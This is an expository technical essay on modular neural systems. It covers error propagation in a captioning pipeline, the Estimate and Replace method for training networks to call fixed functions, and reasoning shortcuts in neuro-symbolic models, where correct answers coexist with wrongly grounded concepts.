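The system has three learned components. A detector takes a photograph and lists words for what it shows, each with a score, from a vocabulary of 1,000. A language model, which doesn't receive the photograph, turns the words into 500 likely sentences. A reranker then compares the sentences with the photograph and picks one. Anyone can read the words and sentences passed between the components, but this doesn't always reveal which component is at fault. One caption read "A blender sitting on top of a cake", although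 there was no blender. The detector had listed "blender" with a low score, the language model had used it in an odd sentence, and the reranker had picked that sentence.

Nushi and colleagues paid online workers to correct the components' outputs on 1,000 photographs. The workers added words to the detector's list and removed others, deleted nonsensical or clumsy sentences, and picked the best of the reranker's top ten captions. After each kind of repair, the researchers ran the rest of the system again and had workers rate the new captions.

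| What the workers corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8% |
| Detector: objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector: activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector: objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three components | 86.9% |

Repairs to the reranker helped more than repairs to the detector, which the system's designers had expected to help most. Correcting the activities lowered the number of satisfactory captions by seven photographs in 1,000. That drop could be chance, but individual cases show how a correction can do harm. One photograph showed a teddy bear wearing glasses at a keyboard, and the system wrote "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer". Workers removed the mistaken word "computer" and marked the remaining words as certain. The language model gave a low probability to a bear in glasses, so the new caption described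 a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear.

Kästner and colleagues cite this case to show that improving a learned component can make the whole system worse, which they say shouldn't happen in properly specified software. The contrast is less sharp than they suggest. If a tax program overstates income by $100 and a second error subtracts $100 later, correcting only the first error makes a correct return wrong. But the programmer could tell from a specification that the remaining fault is in the later module. In the captioning system, it isn't clear that the language model was at fault, since its task was to produce likely sentences and people wear glasses more often than teddy bears do.

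On average, the repairs worked together well. Separately, they raised the share of satisfactory captions by 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 percentage points, a total of 27.5, and together they raised it by 29.1. Thinking about one component at a time may therefore still be useful, but the study shows that it can fail on particular photographs and that even the designers misjudged which component mattered most. The readable messages also made the experiment possible, because workers could not have corrected lists of unlabelled numbers.

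*Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) shows that upgrading one model can make a later model worse, even after developers retrain the later one. Suppose one model learns to tell cats from dogs, and a second uses its output to identify dog breeds. If the first improves by representing all dogs in the same way, the second loses the information it needs to identify breeds. The paper also reports such failures in a realistic system for detecting cars and pedestrians. *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (Salatiello, 2026) lists replacing a module with an upgraded version among the advantages of modular engineering, but that advantage depends on the new version preserving whatever the other modules use.

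### Training and testing modules against a specification

One reply is that developers can write the specification first and train each module to meet it. Training the modules separately isn't enough, because the developers of the captioning system had already trained its three components that way. Castillo-Bolado and colleagues therefore propose that a module's inputs and outputs should follow a shared specification that doesn't depend on how the module is built.

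Researchers tried this on a network that answers questions about pictures. One of its modules maps which parts of a picture to attend to. No correct maps were available for training, so they attached a temporary module that turned the map into an answer, trained the two together, and then discarded the temporary one. The full network scored 54.49%, against 54.87% for a version trained all at once. A redesigned version with stricter message formats, such as map values between 0 and 1, reached 56.66%. The redesign also changed how the network combined its answers and some of the training settings, so the formats may not account for the whole improvement.

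In a second experiment, the researchers trained two versions of a network that differed only in their interfaces, using questions that needed at most five steps in a row. The version with stricter formats made fewer errors on longer questions. Fixing a format can thus improve behaviour, but these experiments measured only the final answers, not whether the maps marked the right objects.

Developers can also guarantee a property of the whole system without specifying every module. Kästner and colleagues describe self-driving cars in which several components suggest a speed and a fixed rule picks the lowest. Someone who knows the rule can be sure the chosen speed never exceeds any component's suggestion, however those components work.

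For modules built from language models, Stoica and colleagues want developers to specify both what a task should achieve and how to check the result. The equation $x^3 - x = 0$ does both, since anyone can check a proposed solution by substituting it. The digit module's task is easy to state, but someone has to look at the picture to check an answer. Language models might help write specifications. *Assistants, Not Architects* (2026) compared specifications that a language model wrote for 11 applications and 5 hardware systems with those of human experts, and reported a 43% failure rate. Those were ordinary systems, not learned modules. Newer models may do better, but even a perfect specification doesn't show that a trained module meets it.

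Replacing a module with ordinary code is the surest way to know what it does, when someone can write that code. In the digit system, the adding program meets its specification for every pair of digits, so testing can focus on the module that reads the pictures, which nobody knows how to write by hand.

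## A network trained to call an existing function: the Estimate and Replace method

A developer who already has a program for part of a task still needs a network that calls it correctly. Estimate and Replace trains a network to do this without labels for the messages. Hadash and colleagues described the method under that name in 2018, and Jacovi and colleagues presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2019, in *Neural network gradient-based learning of black-box function interfaces*. Both papers report early, small-scale experiments on generated questions, and the 2019 paper adds two on scanned digits. Function calling has since become routine for language models. OpenAI's *Function calling* explains it to developers, and *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) traces how it developed.

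### Why gradients stop at an ordinary program

The method assumes that the task splits into a learned part and a fixed part:

$$h^*(x) = h^{bb}\big(h^{arg}_1(x), \dots, h^{arg}_k(x)\big).$$

Here $h^*$ is the whole task and $x$ is the input. Each $h^{arg}_j$ is a network called an argument extractor, which computes one of the arguments, or inputs, to the existing function $h^{bb}$. The function is called a "black box" because the method only runs it and never examines its code. In the earlier question about 7.2 and 4.5, the extractors should produce those two numbers.

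To correct the extractors, the training algorithm has to work out whether a slightly different message would have reduced the error. A comparison program doesn't provide this information. It returns "yes" for 7.2 and 4.5, and still does if the 7.2 becomes 7.1 or 7.3. Its slope is zero almost everywhere, so it doesn't show which way to shift the weights. Many other programs have no slope at all.

Hadash and colleagues considered two ways around this. Developers can rewrite the function in a differentiable form, meaning one with usable slopes, but this may be difficult and can make the function less precise. They can also use reinforcement learning, in which the network tries out messages and is rewarded when the final answer is right. This works with any function, but without gradients to guide training.

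### An estimator that imitates the function

Estimate and Replace trains another neural network, the estimator, to imitate the function. Because the estimator is differentiable, corrections can pass through it to the extractors. For each training example, the procedure has three steps:

1. The extractors read the input $x$ and produce a message $z$.
2. The estimator turns $z$ into an answer, and training compares this with the correct answer $y$ from the dataset. The difference is the task loss.
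3. The real function also receives $z$, and training compares the estimator's answer with the function's. The difference is the function loss.

In simplified form, training minimises

$$L = \ell\big(h^{est}(z),\, y\big) + \lambda\, \ell\big(h^{est}(z),\, h^{bb}(z)\big),$$

where $h^{est}$ is the estimator, $\ell$ measures the difference between two answers, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the function loss.

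The two losses conflict when the message is wrong. Suppose the extractors send the numbers in reverse order, as 4.5 and 7.2. The correct answer to the question is "yes", but the correct output for this message is "no". An estimator that output "yes" would reduce the task loss by compensating for the extractors' mistake, but it would increase the function loss. The better way to reduce both losses is therefore to correct the message. The developers can get the function's outputs by running it, so nobody has to label them.

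During training, an extractor spreads its weight across candidates. It might put 60% on one number in the question and 40% on another, but the real function accepts only one number. Hadash and colleagues therefore used two versions of the function loss, one for these blended messages and one for definite choices.

After training, the developers replace the estimator with the real function. The extractors then have to produce definite outputs, and the function computes the answer exactly.

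### Three training procedures, tested on questions about tables

The developers can train the estimator before the extractors, at the same time, or both. In offline training, they first train the estimator on generated arguments, using the function's outputs as labels. They then freeze it and train the extractors on the task. In online training, they train the estimator and extractors together from scratch, using both losses. In hybrid training, they train the estimator first, then continue with online training.

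The researchers compared these procedures on questions such as "Which countries won more than 7 gold medals?" Each question came with a table of 25 rows and 5 columns and required one of five functions: equal to, less than, greater than, maximum or minimum. The extractors had to choose the function, the column and the number, if the question had one. There were 20,000 training questions and 4,000 test questions. The numbers in the training tables ranged from 1 to 100 and those in the test tables from 300 to 400, so a network that had learned to handle only numbers in the training range would fail.

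Hadash and colleagues reported the following accuracies, each averaged over ten runs. They also tried a variant of offline training in which the task loss could change the estimator.

| Training procedure | Training questions, estimator | Test questions, estimator | Test questions, real function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss only | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Offline | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Offline, estimator free to change | 0.97 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
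| Online | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| Hybrid | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.98 |

With hybrid training, replacing the estimator with the real function, which works equally well on 35 and 350, raised accuracy on the test questions from 0.47 to 0.98. The estimator had not learned to compare numbers in general, but it had been good enough to train the extractors to send the right inputs.

Offline training failed even on the training questions. Hadash and colleagues suspected that freezing the estimator kept the rest of the network from fitting the data. A likely reason is that the estimator had been trained on well-formed arguments and provided a poor training signal for the malformed outputs of untrained extractors.

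The variant with a changeable estimator matters most for interpretability. It answered 97% of the training questions correctly but only 33% of the test questions once the real function replaced the estimator, compared with 98% for hybrid training. The estimator had started as an imitation of the function, but end-task training undid much of that because, without the function loss, the estimator could adapt to whatever the extractors sent. The network still had extractors, an estimator and a fixed format for messages between them. Designing an interface into a network therefore doesn't ensure that the modules use it as intended, and this method relies on the function loss for that.

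Because the researchers had generated the questions, they also knew the correct messages and could check the extractors directly. After about ten passes through the training data, the extractors chose the right function, column and number almost every time. This direct check is better evidence than the accuracy of the final answers, but it requires knowing the correct messages.

### Comparing numbers and adding digits

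A simpler experiment used yes-or-no questions about two numbers, written from ten templates such as "Out of x and y, is the first bigger?" The table shows accuracy on 1,000 test questions for an ordinary network and for one that called the real comparison function.

| Training questions | Ordinary network | With the real function |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.533 | 0.966 |
| 500 | 0.686 | 0.974 |
| 1,000 | 0.859 | 0.968 |
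| 5,000 | 0.931 | 0.995 |
| 10,000 | 0.980 | 1.000 |

With 250 examples, the ordinary network did barely better than chance. It needed about 10,000 to match what the Estimate and Replace network achieved with 500. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since the ordinary network had to learn what "greater" means from the examples, while the other could call a program that already computes it. But the method is designed to use existing programs, and when a suitable one exists, there is little reason to make a network learn the same function from data.

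In the image experiment, the network received handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of scans, and learned only from their sum, without labels for individual digits. The extractor had to turn each image into a number for an ordinary addition function. It identified 98.6% of digits correctly. Few other mappings would work, because the sums of many different combinations are correct only if the extractor converts each image to the digit it shows.

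On sums of ten images, the network's average error was 0.42, compared with 1.42 for the best earlier result that Jacovi and colleagues cited. The 0.42 is consistent with the network misreading 1.4% of digits. At that rate, a sum of ten contains 0.14 misread digits on average, so a misread digit would be off by about three.

The earlier result comes from *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units* (Trask, Hill and colleagues, 2018), which describes layers that learn arithmetic easily. The error of 1.42 belongs to the simpler of these layers, the neural accumulator. Jacovi and colleagues attribute it to NALU, the layer in the title, whose error was 5.11. Training pushes the accumulator's weights towards −1, 0 and 1, so it can do little except add and subtract. It has no external function to call and has to learn to add.

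Trask and colleagues also tested their networks on single images after training them on sums of ten. The network with the neural accumulator gave the right digit 97.6% of the time, again without digit labels. So a network can produce correct digits internally without calling an external program. It seems to be enough that the layer after the image reader can do almost nothing but add. A standard recurrent network, which processes the images one after another, had an error of 1.75 on sums of ten, nearly as low as the accumulator's. But it got no single digits right. It may have failed only because it had never seen a sequence of one image, but one couldn't tell from its accuracy on sums whether it could read a digit.

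### Replacing the lookup table

The remaining experiment gives the most direct evidence about what the messages contain. The network received images of digits and had to return a lookup table's entry for them. The table stayed the same during training. Jacovi and colleagues then replaced it with one the network had never seen, without retraining anything. Accuracy stayed near 0.97 with the real lookup function but fell to about 0.10 with the estimator, the score expected from guessing among ten equally likely values.

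The estimator failed because it had learned the old table's entries along with the lookup operation. The extractor's success is more interesting, because a network could reach the right answers on the old table without reading the digits properly. If the table held the same entry for 3 and for 7, an extractor could send "3" for both without causing errors, either in training or in tests on new images with the old table.

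A new table exposes this confusion unless its entries for the two digits are also equal. If the entries are drawn at random from ten values, the entries for any given pair of digits have a one in ten chance of being equal, so a new table would almost certainly expose an extractor that confused several pairs. The extractor also couldn't have succeeded by memorising which entry belongs with which kind of image, since those entries were no longer correct. Only a message giving the digits themselves still worked with the new table.

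The test therefore establishes what the message means without anyone labeling the messages. It is an example of a more general strategy, in which the developers leave the network unchanged and change how its message is used. If the message carries its intended meaning, the system should give the new correct answers. For the table questions, one could replace "greater than" with "greater than twice" and check whether the network's choice of column and number still leads to the right rows. The strategy works only if the part that uses the message can be replaced and someone can work out the new correct answers.

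### Later methods that don't need an estimator

An estimator has to be good enough to guide training, which is harder when the function is more complicated. Solko-Breslin, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Efficient Learning with Neural Programs*, tested a later method, A-NeSI, that also trains a network to imitate the fixed function. It reached 96.66% accuracy on sums of two digits and 78.10% on sums of four, but only 3.13% on handwritten formulas with up to seven symbols, including multiplication and division signs. They thought this was probably because a complex program is hard to imitate.

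Their own method, ISED, runs the real function during training. The network assigns probabilities to the symbols in each image, and ISED samples about 100 combinations from them and runs the function on each. If the images show "1 + 2" and ISED samples "7 + 2", the function returns 9 instead of 3, and training lowers the probability that the first image is a 7. ISED scored 97.34% on the formulas. It does worse when there are many symbols, because random samples rarely include the right combination. On sums of sixteen digits, it reached about 8%, while a method with more specialised sampling reached 83.52%.

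In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) call it a misconception that systems combining networks with explicit rules need a differentiable fixed part. They describe several ways to train such systems without one. One method finds which symbols would be consistent with the correct answer and uses them as labels for the network. Another calls the fixed program several times and builds an approximate gradient from the results.

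These methods matter to the interpretability claim because they remove one source of wrong messages. When the real function computes every training answer, there is no estimator that could adapt to an extractor's private encoding. Training can still leave a wrong message uncorrected if the function happens to return the right answer for it.

### The argument that an interface makes a network interpretable

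Jacovi and colleagues present interpretability as an additional benefit of the method. Their argument is short and can be set out as follows:

1. The function has a well-defined and familiar interface, so a person can read the message the network sends.
2. The message contributes to the network's final answer.
3. Therefore, the message can serve as an explanation of that answer.

Their example is a language-processing network that uses WordNet, a database that links English words to their synonyms and other related words. The network chooses some words from its input, looks them up and uses the synonyms and antonyms it finds as additional information. According to Jacovi and colleagues, the chosen words help explain the network's prediction because they show where it needed more information.

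The experiments provide good evidence for the claim about reading the message. The extractors' choices matched the labels, and the lookup network kept working with a new table. But the variant with the changeable estimator shows that this evidence comes from the tests rather than the interface.

Being able to read the message is also less useful if nobody can say what the function will do with it. The functions in the 2019 experiments, such as comparing two numbers, were easy to understand because people already knew what they did. In one of Solko-Breslin and colleagues' experiments, a network lists the objects in a photograph and the language model GPT-4 uses the list to name the type of room, out of nine possible types. The interface is clear, but the function is harder to predict. A person can probably guess that a bed means "bedroom", but has no rule for working out the reply to a list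 with a sink, a desk and a lamp.

The message contributes to the answer in all four experiments. The function's output is the final answer, so the input can affect it only through the message.

WordNet is different because another network has to combine its reply with the original text to make a prediction. Suppose the task is to tell whether a film review is favourable, and the review says "The plot was hardly thrilling." The network looks up "thrilling", receives "exciting" and similar words, and correctly predicts that the review is unfavourable because of "hardly", a word it never looked up. A person who saw only the message would probably predict the opposite, because the message is accurate and easy to read but omits the word that decided the outcome.

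Jacovi and colleagues did not build such a system. They left for future work networks that further process a function's output, which Hadash and colleagues had already identified as an additional difficulty for training. The experiments therefore support the argument for systems in which the function's output is the final output, but the example used to illustrate the argument is a kind of system that Jacovi and colleagues didn't test.

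### What the message leaves unexplained

Even when the message determines the answer, it explains only the last step. If the table network selects the silver medals for a question about gold, a reader can see why the answer is wrong. This is an advantage over an ordinary network, which would only list the wrong countries. But the reader can't learn from the message why the extractor chose that column, or which other questions would lead to the same mistake, because the extractor is as opaque as any other neural network. Marra and colleagues make the same point about this whole class of systems. An explanation in terms of the symbols accurately describes the explicit computation, but not how the network produced the symbols.

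How much this matters again depends on what a person sees before predicting the output. Someone who sees ten handwritten digits but not the message has to assume that the extractor reads them correctly. At 98.6% accuracy per digit and with independent errors, it reads all ten correctly about 87% of the time, and all of a hundred digits about 24% of the time. Someone who sees the message can predict the sum exactly in either case. So the system is nearly perfectly composable from the message onwards, but its composability from the handwritten digits depends on the extractor's error rate.

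The paper reports no test of whether people can make such predictions. Its first author co-wrote an essay that explains why one is needed, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherent interpretability is a claim until proven otherwise", and give the example of attention mechanisms, which assign weights to the words in a text. Researchers had regarded these weights as inherently interpretable until later work cast doubt on whether they reflect how a network reaches its decisions. The same caution applies to the claim that complying with an interface makes a network interpretable.

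Jacovi and Goldberg describe a test called forward simulation, in which people see the input and the explanation and try to predict the model's output. The test would show little for number comparison, because anyone who can compare two numbers would pass. It would be worth running on the WordNet system, with one group seeing only the review and another also seeing which words the network looked up. If both groups predicted equally well, seeing those words would not have helped people predict the output.

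A better score in the second group still wouldn't prove that the lookups affected the network's classification. The network might tend to look up gloomy words in reviews it is about to classify as unfavourable, but ignore what WordNet returns. People could then predict the classification well from lookups that had no influence on it. To rule this out, the researchers would also have to intervene, for example by replacing the words sent to WordNet and checking whether the classification changes.

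## When right answers do not fix what the messages mean

End-task training does not correct a wrong message if the function still returns the right answer for it. If the network substitutes the same wrong message for the right one on every input of a certain kind, its messages come to mean something other than their names suggest.

Researchers have studied this mainly in neuro-symbolic predictors, in which a network extracts named concepts from an input and fixed rules compute the answer from those concepts. The digit reader combined with an adding program is a small example. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) review this research in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* and define a reasoning shortcut as a case where such a system answers accurately and obeys its rules but attaches the wrong meanings to its concepts.

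The main example is a car that decides from a dashcam image whether to stop or go. A network detects whether there is a pedestrian and whether there is a red light, and the rule is to stop if there is either. If the network labels every pedestrian as a red light, the car still stops whenever it should, so developers who check only its decisions will find nothing wrong, however many images they collect.

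### The relabelling condition

Let $g$ be the true combination of concepts in an input, such as "pedestrian, no red light", and let $\beta$ be the fixed function that computes the answer. Suppose the network reports $\alpha(g)$ whenever the truth is $g$. End-task training can't detect this relabelling if

$$\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \quad \text{for every combination } g \text{ in the training data.}$$

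The identity, which reports every combination as it is, always meets the condition. Any other $\alpha$ that meets it is a shortcut. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) introduced the condition in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* and used it to count the shortcuts in a task. They assumed that each input has one true combination of concepts and each combination has one correct answer.

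The count depends on which relabellings the network can learn. A joint reader processes the whole input at once, so it can relabel any combination of items as any other. A shared reader applies the same network to each item separately, so it can only relabel individual items, and must relabel each one the same way wherever it appears.

A joint reader that has seen every combination can report each one as any combination with the same answer. If $M$ combinations lead to an answer, there are $M$ choices for each, so there are $M^M$ ways to report them all. The total number of ways is the product of these counts over all answers.

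The table applies this to four tasks, with every combination in the training data. The overview gives the figures for the exclusive-or of two bits. The other figures are calculations from the definition, not published results. All the figures include the intended reading.

| Task | Readings that fit, shared reader | Readings that fit, joint reader |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 1 | about $5 \times 10^{78}$ |
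| Exclusive-or of two bits | 2 | 16 |
| Exclusive-or of three bits | 1 | 65,536 |
| Stop if pedestrian or red light | 4 | 27 |

In the addition task, let $a(d)$ be the digit that a shared reader reports for an image of $d$. Two images of the same digit have the sum $2d$, so the answer is right only if $2a(d) = 2d$, which means $a(d) = d$. This holds for every digit, so only the intended reading fits. A joint reader is much less constrained, because it can report "3, 5" as "5, 3" or "2, 6" without changing the sum.

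The exclusive-or of two bits is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. A shared reader can swap 0 and 1 without changing the answer, because two bits that differ still differ after the swap. It can't report 0 for everything, since it would then get "0, 1" wrong. For each of the four inputs, a joint reader can report either of the two combinations that give the right answer, so it has $2^4 = 16$ possible readings. With three bits, the answer is 1 if the number of ones is odd. Swapping 0 and 1 turns "0, 0, 0" into "1, 1, 1" and changes the answer, so training would correct a shared reader that did this.

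In the driving task, only one combination means "go" and three mean "stop", so a joint reader has $1^1 \times 3^3 = 27$ readings. A shared reader that classified each object in the image as a pedestrian, a red light or something else would still have four readings, because it could report pedestrians as either pedestrians or red lights, and likewise for red lights. Processing objects separately therefore removes the ambiguity in the addition task but not in this one.

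### What a shortcut does to an explanation

Shortcuts are a problem for the definition of composability because people can still predict the output when the network has one. Suppose someone sees a pedestrian in the image, trusts the names of the concepts and applies the rule. They predict that the car will stop, and it does, although the network reported a red light. In general, this person computes $\beta(g)$ and the system computes $\beta(\alpha(g))$, which the condition makes equal. A false interpretation of the network would therefore pass a test in which people only predict outputs on inputs like the training data. The requirement to interpret each part correctly needs a separate test.

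The false interpretation matters as soon as someone uses the message for anything else. If asked why the car stopped, the system would report a red light that wasn't there. Marconato and colleagues also imagine reusing the network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency. In an emergency, the ambulance would then drive on even with pedestrians in the road. Correcting a message by hand could be just as dangerous. If a supervisor deleted the false report of a red light, the car would go, because nothing else in the message records the pedestrian.

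### The image-addition network and sparse training data

The condition helps explain why the image-addition network of Jacovi and colleagues learned to read digits without digit labels. The network used a shared reader and was trained on sums of ten images. The argument below is inferred from the condition and isn't in their paper.

Let $e(d) = a(d) - d$ be the reader's error on digit $d$, and let $n_d$ be the number of times $d$ appears in a sequence. The sum is right only if

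$$\sum_{d=0}^{9} n_d\, e(d) = 0.$$

Each training sequence gives one such equation in the ten unknown errors. Ten sequences whose counts are linearly independent leave only one solution, in which every error is zero. Random sampling soon produces ten such sequences, so a training set of any reasonable size should rule out every systematic relabelling. The network's remaining mistakes, on 1.4% of digits, are likely to be misread images rather than signs of a systematic relabelling. This argument assumes that training uses true sums throughout, but Jacovi and colleagues trained the reader through an estimator, so the argument applies only as far as the estimator imitated addition.

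With too few training examples, shortcuts return even for addition. The overview gives the example of a training set with only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A shared reader could report 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and both sums would still be right. Ten pairs of digits add to 9 and six add to 5, so 60 readings fit. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 leaves only the intended reading, because 5 + 5 = 10 determines the value of 5, the sums containing 5 then determine 4 and 3, and 3 + 2 = 5 determines 2.

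The choice of examples therefore matters more than their number. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tested networks on an addition task with many images but only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits. Eight pairs contained only even digits and eight only odd ones, so a network could exchange even digits for odd ones without changing any training sum. They tried three methods of combining networks with rules, all of which processed the images separately, and scored the results by F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100. Two methods scored above 98 on the sums and the third scored 85, but all three scored below 1 on the digits. Random guessing among ten digits would score about 10, so these networks had learned a consistent but wrong code.

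### How often shortcuts appear

A network may not learn a shortcut even when the task allows one. To measure how often networks do, Marconato and colleagues trained each of the three methods on two tasks, with every combination in the training data, until they had 30 runs with nearly perfect answers. On the exclusive-or of three bits, every run had learned a shortcut. On sums of two digits, 82.9%, 96.7% or 100% of runs had, depending on the method. When the networks had to process each item separately, the share of runs with shortcuts fell to zero for both tasks and all three methods. This matches the table above, where both tasks have a single reading for a shared reader and a great many for a joint one.

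They also tested one of the methods on real driving scenes, with 21 concepts and four possible actions. Trained only on the actions, it scored 71.4 on actions and 39.4 on concepts. Adding concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 but lowered the action score to 68.2. Developers who chose between these two systems by action score would pick the one with the less accurate messages. Poor labels were part of the problem, since many scenes lacked the annotations needed to learn when to turn left.

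Developers can also look for shortcuts before training. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) treat the task as a constraint problem whose solutions are the readings that fit, and use a solver to list them. The table below shows some of their results. The middle columns count the shortcuts, first in total and then only those that never give two concepts the same label. The last column shows how many concepts their repair procedure had to fix by hand to remove every shortcut.

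| Task | Shortcuts | One-to-one shortcuts | Concepts fixed by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | 1 | 1 | 1 of 2 |
| Four sums of digits from 0 to 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 of 5 |
| Sums of even pairs and odd pairs | 35 | 1 | 2 of 10 |
| Logical rules about shapes | at least 10,000 | 3,455 | 8 of 8 |
| Driving decisions | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | 21 of 21 |

The last two tasks used only a few made-up examples, so a full training set would probably leave fewer shortcuts. Even so, fixing one or two concepts settles the rest in the arithmetic tasks, while in the driving task the procedure had to fix all of them, which amounts to specifying the whole intended interpretation.

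Checking only whether two concepts could trade places can miss a shortcut. Takemura and colleagues describe three symbols that stand for 0, 1 and 2. The rules require only that the second symbol come one step after the first and the third one step after the second, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two symbols breaks the rules, but shifting all three by one step does not. A single shortcut shows that a task is unsafe, but showing that there are none can require ruling out an enormous number of relabellings. Takemura and colleagues proved that this problem is coNP-complete, so there is probably no method that is efficient in all cases. Their solver still took less than a second on each of these tasks, although it stopped counting shortcuts at 10,000.

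### What the theory can guarantee

The most useful positive result in the overview concerns identifiability, meaning whether the training data determine the concepts uniquely. If only the identity relabelling meets the condition, any system that fits the answers as well as possible also reads the concepts correctly. This result also assumes something about how the rules handle uncertainty. When the network divides its probability between two messages that lead to different answers, the system must be less confident in its answer than it would be with a definite message. Otherwise it could fit the answers well by hedging between the messages.

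This result assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit. For limited data, the overview describes a result for shared readers that process $k$ items. It requires that $k$ copies of one concept never give the same answer as $k$ copies of another. Addition meets this condition, since two threes and two fours have different sums, but exclusive-or does not, since two zeros and two ones both give 0. If a task doesn't meet the condition, every concept can be wrong even when every answer is right. If it does, the error rate on the concepts is at most proportional to the $k$th root of the error rate on the answers. This guarantee is weak for long inputs. With ten images, halving the bound on digit errors requires cutting the rate of wrong sums by a factor of $2^{10}$, or 1,024.

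For a network that can learn any mapping, the overview's conclusion is much more negative. If more than one combination of concepts leads to the same answer, some network can answer perfectly while getting the concepts completely wrong, and no amount of data can rule it out. A function such as $2c_1 + c_2$ avoids this for two binary concepts, because each of its four answers comes from only one combination. But then the answer reveals the whole message, so the developers have in effect labelled the concepts. Most useful functions discard information. For example, the answer "stop" doesn't identify what the car is stopping for.

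### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts, but this can take a lot of work. In the worst case, a joint reader needs labels for every combination, because it can read the labelled combinations correctly and still assign the wrong concepts to the others. Separate processing also helps here, since a shared reader that learns to recognise a 7 in one pair will recognise it in every pair.

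A few well-chosen labels may be enough to fix the meanings. Takemura and colleagues give an example with four digits and two rules: 0 + 3 = 3 and 1 + 2 = 3. Eight one-to-one readings fit these rules. Labeling the 0 leaves two of them, and also labeling the 1 leaves only the intended one.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, propose a method that needs fewer labels. Developers provide a few labelled examples of each concept, and the network classifies new inputs by their similarity to these prototypes. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses a single labelled image per digit to decide between readings that fit the answers equally well. Both methods depend on the network placing images of the same concept close together, since otherwise one labelled 7 does not fix the meaning of other 7s. This is plausible for handwritten digits but less so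 for street scenes, and according to the overview, prototypes did not remove all shortcuts in the driving task.

Training on several tasks at once leaves fewer readings, since a relabelling has to give the right answers to all of them, but the tasks have to complement each other. The two examples 4 + 5 and 3 + 2 have 60 readings when the network learns only the sum. If it also has to learn whether the first digit is greater than the second, 15 remain. If it has to learn the product instead, four remain, because exchanging 4 and 5 changes neither their sum nor their product, and the same goes for 3 and 2. The overview incorrectly says that the product leaves only the intended reading. With all three tasks, only the intended reading fits.

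Training on both sums and products can work very well in practice. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tried it on a training set with three pairs of digits. Networks trained only on sums scored 0 on the digits, those trained only on products scored between 38 and 78, and those trained on both scored at least 98. Jacovi and colleagues relied on the same principle when they replaced the lookup table in their experiment, but they used the second function for testing after training rather than for training itself.

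Another remedy is to require a second network to reconstruct the input from the message and details such as handwriting style. This discourages the reader from reporting two different digits as the same one, because the message would no longer determine which digit to draw. It doesn't prevent the reader from swapping digits, since the second network can learn the swapped code. In the experiment with even and odd pairs, reconstruction alone left the digit scores near zero. Adding some concept labels and a penalty that encouraged the network to use all the digits raised the scores to 96 and 98 for two of the methods, but only to 47 for the third. In street scenes, reconstructing the image is also a hard problem in its own right.

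Processing each object separately needs no labels, and it removed every shortcut in the two tasks with complete data. But the input must first be divided into objects. Two scanned digits arrive as two images, while a dashcam image needs a detector to find the pedestrians, and the detector makes errors.

Developers can sometimes add a rule instead. For example, if the rules state that a red light and a green light never appear together, a network can no longer report pedestrians as red lights in scenes where the light is green. This works only if the rule is true and the data include such scenes. In arithmetic tasks, developers can't add a rule to make the digits easier to tell apart.

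When none of these remedies is practical, developers can still find out which concepts to distrust. The overview describes a method that trains several networks on the same task, in a way that favors different readings, and compares their messages. If the networks agree on green lights but disagree on pedestrians and red lights, right answers evidently don't determine what the messages for the last two mean. Five to ten networks were enough in the experiments. Agreement is weaker evidence that a concept can be trusted, because all the networks may have learned the same shortcut. The disagreements also show where a few labels would help most.

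### When the network learns the function too

So far the function that computes the answer from the concepts has been fixed, but in many concept-based models it is a second learned component. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to these models. With a learned function $\beta'$, the condition becomes $\beta'(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g)$, so a wrong relabelling can still give the right answers if $\beta'$ changes to match it.

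Some of these solutions are harmless. If the network consistently uses "concept 1" for pedestrians and "concept 2" for red lights, and the function treats them accordingly, someone can attach the right names later. Renaming can't repair others. In the overview's example, a model learns to tell whether the sum of two digits is odd, using pairs that are both even, both odd, or odd followed by even. It could report odd digits as 1 and even digits as 0, then subtract the second reported value from the first. This gives the right answer for all three kinds of pair, but −1 for an even digit followed by an odd one.

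Remedies are less effective here because the concepts and the function can both be wrong. Concept labels can make the concepts accurate while the model still learns the wrong function. Bortolotti and colleagues found that even combinations of remedies often failed to get both right. Jacovi and colleagues' design therefore has an advantage, because its function is fixed and known.

It is unclear how far this applies to large language models. Marconato and colleagues expect these models' training to provide some protection, as concept labels and multiple tasks do, because a model has to distinguish colours and shapes to match huge numbers of images with their captions. But they also cite studies from 2025 in which models that process images and text failed to recognise some basic visual concepts. In another 2025 study, language models were asked to name the concepts in an input and write a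 program that uses them. The models sometimes produced badly grounded concepts and still scored well. The overview treats this as an analogue of reasoning shortcuts with a different cause, since no fixed function creates the ambiguity.

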